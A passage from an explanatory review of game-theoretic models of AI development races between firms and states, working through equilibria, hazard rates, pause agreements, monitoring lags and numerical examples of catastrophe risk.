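since each unit of safety given up now costs a winner 1 + C instead of 1. With η = 1, m = 10 and C = 2, both states choose 0.6 and the risk is 40 percent. In the two-option version with the same numbers, a mutual pause is stable. It survives because the model rules out small cuts. A state facing a fully safe rival wouldn't want to go all the way down to 0.85, but it would gain by going to about 0.94, and the rival would then respond.

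Full safety under free choice requires a C of at least 4. Above that, the two-option model is more pessimistic because both states racing remains an equilibrium until C reaches 8.9, whereas under free choice full safety is the only equilibrium. Roussel and colleagues defend the restriction to two options by arguing that government policy is coarse. That seems reasonable if an agreement could reliably detect small violations, but much less so if states could secretly reduce their precautions during an official pause. Roussel and colleagues suggest extending the model with a third option, continuing development with more attention to safety.

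The payoff from a pause is a bigger problem. Since somebody always wins in this model, a "moratorium" here is really a careful race to superintelligence. Suppose instead that a mutual pause means nobody builds it and each state keeps a status quo worth q. A state that breaks the pause has no competitor, so it eventually succeeds and gets s − (1 − s)C. It prefers to keep pausing when

C ≥ (s − q)/(1 − s)

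The threshold is about 2.3 at q = 0.5 and about 4.3 at q = 0.2. Luck no longer appears in the condition because there is no rival to beat.

Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, which σ is meant to represent, makes no difference in this variant either. If p is the probability that it is possible, a state that breaks the pause gets s − (1 − s)C with probability p and keeps q otherwise. Whatever p is, this beats a certain q under the same condition as before. Doubt about feasibility would favour a pause only if the attempt were expensive, and the model includes no such expense.

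The other unknown is C. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments see the cost of losing control as rising, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and official measures such as the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. This evidence shows growing concern, but none of it measures how a government would weigh a catastrophe against a victory, and the official measures date from 2023 and 2024. A high C would also not be enough by itself. Roussel and colleagues accept that a pause could be in each state's interest and still fail because neither could verify that the other had stopped.

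## Races with an unknown finishing date

The contests described so far determine who wins but not when. Timing matters to a team deciding how much to hurry, because a later breakthrough leaves more time for safety work but delays the benefits and gives rivals longer to get there first. Models usually represent an uncertain date by giving each team a hazard rate, its chance of a breakthrough per unit of time.

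### Two teams with constant hazard rates

Suppose team A has a constant hazard rate a and team B a constant hazard rate b, and neither team's luck affects the other's. The probability that A has not succeeded by time t is e^(−at), and for B it is e^(−bt). The race is therefore still open at time t with probability e^(−(a + b)t). Adding up this probability over all future times gives the expected wait:

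expected wait = ∫ e^(−(a + b)t) dt = 1/(a + b)

A wins at time t if the race is still open and A then succeeds, so

P(A wins) = ∫ a·e^(−(a + b)t) dt = a/(a + b)

Each team's chance of winning equals its hazard rate divided by the sum of all teams' hazard rates. This is the share form of the contest, with hazard rates in place of performance.

If A's rate is 0.3 a year and B's is 0.2, their combined rate is 0.5, so the expected wait is two years and A wins 60 percent of the time. Suppose each team's win would carry a 10 percent risk of disaster, and A then doubles its rate to 0.6 by cutting safety, which raises its own risk to 30 percent. The expected wait drops to 1.25 years, A's chance of winning rises to 75 percent, and the overall disaster risk rises from 10 to 25 percent. B's chance of winning falls from 40 to 25 percent, although its rate hasn't changed.

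With constant rates, the expected remaining wait stays the same however long a race has run. About 37 percent of the original races are still open after two years, and those are expected to last another two years. This assumption suits a search for a new idea, where failed attempts don't show how close success is. It suits gradual progress less well, and it rules out a lead that a rival could watch and react to.

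### Speed, safety and the number of firms

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe but delays arrival.

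If more firms share the same total resources, the industry shifts towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Below a critical market size, achieving AGI has a positive expected payoff for the firms, while above it the expected payoff is negative and they race anyway. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI safer below the critical size and more dangerous above it.

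A small example with constant hazard rates, simpler than the paper's model and not taken from it, produces the same pattern. Each of N firms has resources R and spends a share x of them on speed. Its hazard rate is xR a year, and if it wins, the probability of disaster is x. A safe win pays 1, a rival's safe win pays 0, and a disaster costs every firm 1. With a discount rate of 5 percent a year, firm i can expect

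u_i = [x_i·R·(1 − 2x_i) − Σ x_j·R·x_j] / (0.05 + R·Σx)

The sum in the numerator covers the rivals, and the sum in the denominator covers all the firms. In a symmetric equilibrium, no firm gains by changing x slightly, which requires

1 − 4x = u, or x = (1 − u)/4

The left side of the first equation is the gain from a little more speed, minus the extra danger in the firm's own wins. Winning also ends the race, so the firm gives up u, the race's value to the firm, and it hurries less when u is higher.

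The table shows the equilibria when the industry's total resources are 1.5, which means that spending everything on speed would produce an average of 1.5 breakthroughs a year.

| Firms | Share spent on speed (also the disaster risk) | Expected wait | Each firm's payoff | Disaster risk if all resources double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 6.7 years | 0.60 | 7.6% |
| 2 | 21.0% | 3.2 years | 0.16 | 20.6% |
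| 3 | 25.0% | 2.7 years | 0 | 25.0% |
| 5 | 28.1% | 2.4 years | −0.12 | 28.3% |
| 10 | 30.2% | 2.2 years | −0.21 | 30.6% |

Adding firms makes the race worth less to each one, because each has a smaller chance of winning the prize but still suffers the full harm of any disaster. Each firm then has less reason to let the race continue, so it spends more on speed.

The effect of extra resources on risk changes sign sharply at the critical market size, which is three firms here. Extra resources bring the outcome closer, so discounting shrinks it less. With two firms the outcome is worth having, so bringing it closer raises u and the firms become more careful. With five firms the outcome is bad on average, so bringing it closer lowers u and each firm tries harder to win first. The effects near the cutoff are small, and doubling the resources of five firms adds only 0.2 percentage points of risk.

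The cutoff also depends on how bad a disaster is. If each firm loses δ instead of 1 in a disaster, the cutoff in the example becomes 2 + 1/δ firms. With a δ of 0.1, racing has a negative expected value only if there are more than 12 firms. With a δ of 10, three firms are enough.

A firm may stay in a race with a negative expected value because dropping out would be worse. With five firms in the example, each gets −0.12 by racing, but a firm that drops out while the others carry on gets −0.24, because it still suffers from their disasters and can no longer win. If nobody raced, each would get 0. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda likewise explains that a catastrophe affects firms whether or not they take part, so they may as well try to win. Bueno de Mesquita adds there that firms in this position might sincerely support industry-wide rules,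 since common limits would reduce the pressure on all of them.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation, regulation of resources, commitment devices and cautious public entry can each improve welfare in some conditions. In the two-firm case, if one firm credibly commits to limiting its speed share to 16 percent, its rival's best response falls from 21 to about 19.5 percent, and the disaster risk drops to 18 percent. The rival's payoff rises from 0.16 to 0.22, while the committed firm's rises only to 0.17. A publicly supported project that puts safety first can have a similar effect on private firms, and it also has some chance of winning the race.

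The finding about the number of firms doesn't hold in every dangerous race. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, analyses players whose unsafe activity threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. Having at least two competitors creates the danger, but adding more makes play less reckless. In equilibrium, all players choose the same level of activity, even if they value the prize differently, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels can be equilibria. The case for merging AI companies therefore depends on how the danger arises as well as on the number of competitors.

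### The value of waiting and the fear of being overtaken

In the example above, safety depends on how a firm spends its money, however long the race takes. Time itself can also help, if researchers keep learning how to make systems safe. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first appeared in December 2025, models two states that can each deploy AGI at any moment. If a state deploys after t years of safety research, the probability that its system is safe is

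q = 1 − e^(−λt)

Here λ is the rate of safety learning. AGI is worth V, deploying it costs I, and a disaster costs each state D. If the system is safe, the state that did not deploy gets a share S of the value. The two payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I

follower: SqV − (1 − q)D

Suppose λ = 0.2, V = 5, I = 1, D = 20 and S = 0, so the winner takes everything. The payoffs at four possible dates are as follows.

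| Years of safety research | Chance that AGI is safe | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 20% | −16 | −16 |
| 5 | 63% | −5.2 | −7.4 |
| 9.2 | 84% | 0 | −3.2 |
| 17.2 | 97% | 3.2 | −0.6 |

A state with no rival would break even by deploying in year 9.2, so it would not deploy earlier. With a discount rate of 5 percent a year, it would do best to wait until year 17.2, because until then the extra safety outweighs the loss from delay.

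A rival gives each state a reason to deploy earlier. Suppose both plan to deploy in year 17.2. Either could raise its payoff from −0.6 to 3.2 by deploying just before the other. The other then has a reason to move earlier still, and so on until year 1.1, when leading is no better than following. At that point each state expects a payoff of −16, and the probability of disaster is 80 percent.

Tan calls the range in which a state deploys at an expected loss the "suicide region". Tan defines it by two thresholds for V. Above the preemption threshold, a state would rather lead than follow:

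V_P = I / ((1 − 2S)q)

Above the survival threshold, deploying has a positive expected payoff:

V_S = (I + (1 − q)D) / ((1 − S)q)

After five years in the example, these are 1.6 and 13.2, so a value of 5 lies well inside the region. D appears in the survival threshold but not in the preemption threshold, because a state loses the same amount in a disaster whoever caused it. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Doubling D to 40 would make a state without a rival wait about three years longer, but the two rivals would still deploy in year 1.1 and each expect to lose 32.

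The region exists whenever D is greater than S·I/((1 − 2S)(1 − q)), which any positive D satisfies when S is 0. Tan's proof gives a different condition that still contains V, and the next proposition gives the region's width with the wrong sign. Neither error affects the conclusion that a higher D widens the region.

The cancellation depends heavily on what the other state is doing, because it comes from comparing deploying now with following a rival who deploys now. If the rival is holding back, waiting brings no immediate loss. Suppose safety research had stopped in year 5 and neither state could improve its odds. Deploying would yield a payoff of −5.2 and mutual restraint would yield 0, so restraint would be a best response to restraint. This is the trust dilemma described earlier, in which the size of D matters a great deal.

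Tan recognises that other models give this result, citing the RAND report, in which restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that RAND's players choose before the race begins, whereas the states in Tan's model are already racing and take their rival's acceleration for granted. Tan's conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. For a nuclear standoff, where Tan assumes that waiting preserves the status quo, the same calculation gives a threshold that rises with D.

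Growing safety knowledge partly restores Tan's conclusion. If both states know that deployment will eventually be worthwhile for at least one of them, each has to worry that the other will deploy slightly earlier, and the plan to wait can unravel as it did in the table. But this requires that a state can always deploy just before its rival and that neither can detect the other's preparations and respond. Tan does not solve for the best time to deploy and leaves the value of the option to wait as a question for future research.

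The cancellation of D does not require the states to be equally exposed to a disaster, although Tan lists unequal exposure as a limitation. Each state compares its own two payoffs, so its own D cancels even if its rival's is ten times larger. The cancellation would fail if a state's own losses depended on who deployed, as they would if a law made the deployer of an unsafe system pay an extra amount. Tan calculates that a penalty of 2D would raise the preemption threshold to the level at which the states' combined expected payoff is zero, but accepts that nobody could post collateral worth twice a global catastrophe.

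The cancellation also fails when safety is unequal. If a state thinks its own system would be safe with probability 0.63 and its rival's with probability 0.53, deploying first seems to reduce the expected loss from disaster by 0.1 × D, or 2. That exceeds the cost of deployment, so the state prefers to lead regardless of what AGI is worth. Tan calls this gain the saviour premium. It grows with D, so the states most afraid of a disaster can have the strongest reason to hurry.

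Tan doesn't discuss the reverse case, but the same formula covers it. A state that thinks its rival is safer by the same margin has a preemption threshold of 4.7 instead of 1.6, and the threshold rises with D. Fear of disaster would therefore restrain the more dangerous state if both agreed on which one that was, but it would restrain neither if each thought itself safer.

The result can hold even when the follower gets part of the prize. If the follower gets a quarter of the value, the preemption threshold after five years doubles to 3.2, which is still below 5. At a value of 5, preemption stops being attractive once the follower's share reaches about 34 percent. Closing the region at every value takes a share of 47 percent, and this figure approaches one half as D grows. Tan suggests a windfall clause to raise the follower's share, but it would face the credibility problem already described.

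Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster, a "warning shot", would not slow the race, since it would mainly raise the states' estimates of D. This follows if each state is sure that its rival will deploy. In a trust dilemma, however, shared fear could make restraint easier to sustain.

### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

Neither model quantifies the incentive to race. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan splits this incentive into parts and calculates each part for one scenario. In it, three labs divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers during a takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

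A lab's research share determines its arrival date, so the date is not random. Chance determines whether a disaster occurs, through a hazard that all the labs share, and which lab wins a commercial prize, through a logistic contest in which arriving earlier improves a lab's odds. Part of the hazard comes from each month a capable model is in use, and part from each step up in capability. Safety knowledge grows with time and reduces both parts. Slowing down therefore means more months of exposure, but also more safety knowledge at every level of capability.

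Gan calls the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay the value of a month. A cumulative hazard of H corresponds to a disaster probability of 1 − e^(−H), so a 75 percent probability is a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. Labs slow down until the value of a month falls to a hurdle, which depends on who is choosing:

| Who chooses the research share | Hurdle | Value in the scenario |
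|---|---|---|
| One common rule for all labs | r | 0.25% a month |
| Each lab separately, with no reward for arriving early | Nr | 0.75% a month |
| Each lab separately, in a contest for the prize | Nr + κ(N − 1)w | 8.3% a month |

Here r is the monthly discount rate, N the number of labs, κ the sensitivity of the contest to arrival dates, and w the prize as a share of everything the labs stand to gain. The hurdle rises from r to Nr because each lab counts only its own share, 1/N, of the hazard that its speed adds. Gan calls this the hazard externality. The contest adds κ(N − 1)w because a lab that arrives earlier takes some of its rivals' chances of winning. Under a common rule all the labs arrive together, so no lab improves its chance of winning by hurrying.

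The resulting outcomes differ enormously:

| Situation | Research share | Takeoff period | Disaster probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No hazard externality | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so labs finish the race within six years even with a tiny research share. The common rule therefore comes close to halting capability research, which customers and governments might not accept. If the rule can delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best research share is 7.7 percent and the disaster probability is 47 percent.

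The share of the gap in disaster probability between racing and the common rule that comes from the contest depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap, while removing it after the externality closes only the remaining 39 percent, for an average of 65 percent. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates responds three times as strongly to every reward for speed, including the prize.

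### Which numbers are assumed

These figures are not estimates of how dangerous any real lab is. Four of the inputs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose or fitted the others.

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Number of labs | 3 | AI Futures Project's example |
| Takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's example |
| Disaster probability at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's example |
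| Disaster probability if a government caps each company's risk | 40% | AI Futures Project's example |
| Research share of racing labs | 50% | Imposed |
| Safety share | 5% | Assumed |
| Growth of computing power | Doubles every six months | Assumed |
| Prize as a share of the labs' total stake | 50% | Assumed |
| Discount rate | 0.25% a month | Assumed |
| Rate of safety learning | 0.086 a month | Fitted to the 40% figure |
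| Contest sensitivity κ | 0.075 a month | Fitted to the 50% research share |

The last row matters most for the decomposition. Gan assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into research, then chooses κ so that the contest supplies whatever incentive is missing. As Gan acknowledges, this partly builds in the contest's large contribution. The calculation supports the claim that, if labs race this fast and know the danger is this great, discounting and the hazard externality are far too weak to explain their behaviour.

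With a full-speed disaster probability of 25 percent, the average contribution of the contest falls from 65 to 44 percent. If the probability is below about 11.8 percent, no value of κ fits, because labs would put more than half of their computing power into research even without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Gan argues that the probability in a fast takeoff should be higher than in these general estimates, which seems fair. But in the model, labs know the true hazard, while real labs act on what they believe. Labs that believe the probability is 10 percent could race this fast without any contest, even if the true figure were 75 percent.

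The number of labs also has a large effect. With two labs, the research share is 11 percent and the probability of disaster is 53 percent. With four or five, the labs put everything except the 5 percent for safety into research, and the probability rises to 81 percent. Each new lab brings its own computing power, whereas the firms in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues share a fixed pool. The calculation assumes that, at any given research share, the industry's total hazard is the same regardless of the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own hazard instead, research shares can fall as labs join, but total risk in the scenario still rises as the number of labs grows from one to five.

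Restraint by a single lab achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three labs cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the disaster probability falls to 57 percent, a drop 27 percent as large as the one from a common rule. Rivals respond to a small cut by slowing down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins. With three labs, the scenario's prize is exactly at that threshold.

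Open publication has a much larger effect. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would take into account all the danger its research added to the shared frontier. The labs would then choose the same pace as under a common rule. Gan treats this as an ideal case because labs actually publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can use what they publish.

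### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, the US president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to put in place internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit the speed of development.

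*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* applies the scenario to it. Each lab still chooses its own research share and faces the same hurdle of 8.3 percent a month, so the race doesn't slow down. The audits could still lower risk by making labs do more for safety. If every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the labs would respond to the added safety by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent, the most that the remaining computing power allows. The disaster probability would fall from 75 to 54 percent, a smaller drop than without this risk compensation, which means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. With the same 25 percent safety share and a common rule on research, the probability would be 4 percent.

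If audits instead made safety research more productive, the labs would again speed up. A 25 percent improvement would cut the disaster probability from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept the same pace, but only to 66 percent once they adjusted. Across the improvements Gan tests, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk.

The prediction that the accord won't slow the race follows from how the model represents audits, which can change the amount or productivity of safety work but can't delay a lab. The model leaves out the possibility that an auditor's findings would lead a board to postpone a training run or a release. However, the accord doesn't require a board to do so, and a lab that did would be the only one to fall behind, while its rivals would share the benefit.

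## Races in which rivals watch and respond

In most of the models so far, each team chooses its safety effort or speed once. Real developers see at least some of what their rivals do and can change course, so a team may pause when a rival pauses and sprint when a rival sprints. Each team's choice therefore depends on how it expects rivals to respond, including some responses that they only threaten.

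A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of plans that no player would want to abandon at any point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. Suppose A announces that it will keep racing even if B stops. If B believes this, B may have no reason to stop, so A never has to act on its announcement, and the two plans can form a Nash equilibrium. But the plans are not subgame perfect if A would do better to stop once B had stopped.

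### When stopping is final

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance their technology at the same steady speed. Once a firm stops, it can never restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The hazard rate of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends on the frontier, the more advanced of the two technologies. Once both firms have stopped, the hazard disappears and they keep earning profits from the technology they have built. If only one firm stops, the danger remains because its rival is still advancing the frontier.

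Continuing for another moment raises all of a firm's later profits by some percentage but risks losing them all. If its rival is standing still, a firm therefore gains from continuing as long as its own progress makes its profit grow at a rate above the hazard rate. That growth rate depends on the rival's position. In every subgame-perfect equilibrium, the frontier gets at least as far as a firm would take it if its rival had never left the starting line, and no further than the point where a firm level with its rival would stop if it expected the rival to stay there.

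In one of their examples, the logistic contest formula divides a market between the firms. Suppose a firm's progress makes the prize grow by 30 percent a year and, when the firms are level, also adds 50 percent a year by taking market share from the rival. The disaster probabilities below come from a hazard rate of 0.2·e^(0.4t) a year after t years of racing.

| Stopping point | Years of racing | Probability of disaster by then |
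|---|---|---|
| Both firms bound to the best common date | 1.0 | 22% |
| Rival stuck at the start (lower bound) | 1.9 | 44% |
| Rival frozen level with the firm (upper bound) | 3.5 | 78% |

The upper bound comes from reasoning backwards. At year 3.5, a firm whose rival has stopped would stop too, because further progress is no longer worth the hazard. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops then, its rival will see this and stop as well. Racing on could at best give it what it would get by racing against a stopped rival, which by then is less than it gets from stopping.

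With these numbers, Fudenberg and Koh plot an equilibrium in which both firms stop at the upper bound. Perfect observation keeps the race finite, but the race can still be very dangerous. The firms stop so late because each counts taking market share as a gain, although neither takes any when both advance together.

### Slow news and distrust

A firm may learn only after a delay that its rival has stopped. During that delay the rival keeps taking its market, and the hazard continues. To isolate this effect, Fudenberg and Koh use a simpler example with a constant hazard rate λ. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, and r is the discount rate. Stopping first is better than racing forever if the rate at which news arrives is above

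rα / (λ − α + β)

The parameter values are r = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and λ = 1. If the unit of time is a year, the threshold is one fifteenth, so there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops only if news takes more than 15 years on average. This result offers limited reassurance because it relies on a hazard rate of λ = 1, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster each year and makes almost any chance of ending the race worth taking. At λ = 0.55, the critical delay falls to six years.

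If news travels faster than this, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of the example. Each would rather stop second, so they enter a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to stop. When news is fast, the expected overshoot beyond the upper bound is at most proportional to the average delay, because a firm that outlasts its rival gains only the profit it earns before learning that the rival has stopped.

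Doubt about the rival does more damage. Suppose each firm might be of a type that never stops, whatever happens. With the numbers above and an average delay of two years, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational:

- Below about 9 percent, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- Between 9 and 17 percent, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop together at once, and another in which they never stop.
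- Above 17 percent, racing forever is no longer certain in any equilibrium. At 50 percent, two rational firms race forever with a probability of at most 4.4 percent.

The last figure applies only if both firms really are rational. If each is rational with probability 50 percent, then in 75 percent of cases at least one firm never stops, and disaster eventually follows. The thresholds are also low because the technology is so dangerous. At λ = 0.55, the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium unless each thinks the other is at least 44 percent likely to be rational.

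Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can make stopping harder. A firm that stops first benefits, because a rational rival follows sooner. But a firm that has agreed to stop on a set date also has more reason to keep racing until it sees proof that the other has stopped. If each firm thinks the other is 8 percent likely to be rational, an agreed stop is possible when news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive, but not when it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years. Below seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. In this example, the harmful effect arises only when the probability that a rival is rational is between roughly 7 and 12 percent, so it is a weak argument against monitoring in general.

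### When firms can pause and resume

Companies that pause can usually start again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, allow for this by letting each firm choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and change it at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. When the frontier is above it, both firms face a common hazard, which continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

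Profits again depend on α and β. For illustration, suppose α is 20 percent a year at full speed, β is 10 percent, the discount rate r is 15 percent and g is one half. The hazard rate is a constant λ above the threshold. If the firms start level on the threshold, the payoff to each, measured in years of current profit, is

pacing together at speed g: 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 10

racing together: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

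Pacing is worth more when λ is above (1 − g)(α − β), or 5 percent a year. The other important cutoff applies to a leader on the threshold whose rival always races. If the leader paces, nobody is in danger until the rival catches up. Racing adds (1 − g)α to the leader's profit growth but exposes it to the risk λ, so the leader prefers to pace for a while when λ is above 10 percent.

These cutoffs separate three cases for Markov-perfect equilibria, in which each firm's plan depends only on the firms' current positions. Below 5 percent, both firms racing everywhere is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium has them pace forever from a level start on the threshold. Between 5 and 10 percent, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above 10 percent, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing everywhere is not. If the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective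 hazard", the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as it is under the growing hazard.

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races. The leader may pause at once to let the other firm catch up or first race further above the threshold, depending on the gap and the danger. Tied firms race while they are below the threshold and match the threshold's speed once they reach it. If they are slightly above it, they pause. If they are far above it, they race, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. At a hazard rate of 7 percent, tied firms pause only if safety can catch up within about 1.7 years. Two firms that would have cooperated by pausing earlier can therefore end up racing because they are too far above the threshold, even though their preferences have not changed.

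Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patience all favour pacing. In a version where the hazard grows steadily with distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

### Punishments and the risk they leave

Firms can also base their plans on what happened earlier. Under a grim trigger, for example, both firms pace until either departs from the agreed path, and then race forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, permanent pacing is possible in a subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together at every stage. The threat is believable because racing is each firm's best reply to a rival that races.

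Perpetual racing is the only subgame-perfect outcome from a level start on the threshold if the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β) and

r + effective hazard > (α² + β²)/(α − β)

The second condition is hard to meet. Its right side is 50 percent a year in the example, so with a hazard rate of 3 percent, the firms would need a discount rate above 47 percent. If the firms are more patient than that, permanent pacing is still impossible, but the theorem doesn't rule out other arrangements. Cooperation isn't necessarily safe. In part of the range where racing and pacing are both equilibria, firms that are patient enough can earn more than they would by pacing if they take turns advancing above the threshold while the other waits.

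Fudenberg and Koh also bound the probability of disaster across all subgame-perfect equilibria. Each firm is guaranteed a minimum payoff because it can always pause, and its rival, which also wants to survive, then has a reason to be careful. If the firms spent too long in danger, their average payoff would fall below that minimum, so no equilibrium can involve that much danger. The bound requires a discount rate above α, safety that advances at more than half of full speed, and a level start on the threshold.

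The bound has an explicit formula, but it can be loose. With α = 1 percent, β = 0.5 percent, r = 5 percent, g = 0.9 and a constant hazard rate of 25 percent a year above the threshold, racing for ten years would cause a disaster with probability 92 percent. The bound lowers this only to 84 percent, although the pacing equilibrium carries no risk. Over longer periods the bound approaches 100 percent, because discounting leads firms to give little weight to distant disasters. The bound shows that some caution is unavoidable in equilibrium, but it doesn't guarantee safety.

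### Progress that rivals cannot see

A company usually has internal models that are more capable than any it has released. In an extension of the game, a rival sees a model only after a fixed lag, when the company deploys it. A company that breaks an agreement to pace development can therefore race unseen during the lag and keep its lead, even if its rival races afterwards.

In the example with α = 20 percent, the longest lag at which pacing can survive depends heavily on the danger:

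| Hazard rate above the threshold | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | None |
| 5.5% | 1 year |
| 7% | 4.7 years |
| 9% | 14 years |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

Joint racing remains a Nash equilibrium at every lag, so visibility makes pacing possible but not certain. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator working inside the company. Their calculation assumes that a model creates neither profit nor risk until it is deployed. If companies use dangerous models internally first, hidden progress is worse than the table indicates, because the danger can begin before the rival has seen anything.

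### When one side falls behind

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states whose research advances by chance, so either can fall behind. Both can see each other's knowledge level, which is 1, 2 or 3. In each period, a state can wait or try to deploy any version of the technology up to its level. A more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster, and the same version becomes safer as the state learns more. At level 3, a state can win without risk. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −e if it loses, where e is the enmity between the states, and −1 if there is a disaster.

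Suppose research is slow enough to ignore, and each attempt to deploy the weakest version has a 14 percent chance of ending the race, in either victory or disaster. Disaster accounts for 11 of those 14 percentage points for a state at level 1, but only 1 point for a state at level 2. If both states are at level 2 and enmity is 0.9, both deploy the weakest version and the race ends in disaster about 7 percent of the time. If one state is still at level 1, it also tries to deploy, because otherwise it will almost certainly lose, and the risk of disaster rises to about 43 percent. If enmity is 0.5, the state at level 1 prefers to wait, and the race is slightly safer than when both states are at level 2.

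Stafford and colleagues prove a general version of this pattern for some ranges of the other parameters. The result depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that an attempt with the weakest version ends the race. A gap is more dangerous than a tie when this product is high, and less dangerous when it is moderate. When the product is at most twice the disaster risk of a cautious attempt, nobody deploys before level 3. The factor of two arises because tied states that both wait each expect to lose half the time, so an attempt spares them only half the harm of losing.

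This differs from the basic game with public information, where level teams are the most dangerous, probably partly because these states choose among a few versions, so neither can take the lead with a tiny cut in safety. Stafford and colleagues also caution against concluding that other countries should help a laggard catch up, because a state too far behind to win may not take risks at all, and help could make it capable enough to start. They suggest that reducing enmity may work better, since in their model higher enmity never lowers the risk.

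### A dilemma or a coordination problem

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, racing is each side's best choice whatever its rival does. In a coordination problem, or trust dilemma, each side would stop racing if it were sure the other would too. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a rabbit alone.

In the pacing example, the same race can be either, depending on whether rivals can respond. Suppose the hazard rate is 7 percent and the two firms, level on the threshold, must each choose a speed and keep to it. The payoffs, again in years of current profit with A's first, are as follows.

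| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 10, 10 | 4.5, 14.3 |
| **A races** | 14.3, 4.5 | 8.3, 8.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. But if B sees A speed up and responds at once, A gets 8.3 instead of 14.3. That is less than the 10 it gives up, so A paces as long as it expects B to pace. Above a hazard rate of 10 percent, even the one-time choice is a coordination problem. Below 5 percent, it is neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a coordination problem, because both firms would rather race together than pace together.

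*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post from 2026, makes the case for coordination without relying on responses. Let W be the value of winning with a safe system, D the harm of a catastrophe and q the probability that the winner loses control of its system. If nobody builds, everyone gets 0. Racing against a side that has paused pays (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative when

q > W/(W + D)

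Above that threshold, pausing is the best reply to a pause. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. The formula doesn't include how bad losing the race would be, because a side that knows its rival has paused can't lose.

It does matter to a side that is unsure of its rival. In the post's main version, losing is as bad as winning is good, and pausing is worthwhile only if the probability that the rival also pauses is above (1 − q)W/(qD). With D nine times W, this threshold is 63 percent when q is 15 percent and 44 percent when q is 20 percent. A treaty would therefore need enough verification to make each side that confident the other will pause, but it wouldn't have to make cheating impossible.

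Statements by company leaders give this reading some support. Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange at Davos in January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that. But players in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a joint pause, so the remarks don't show that either company would keep to one if it could break it undetected.

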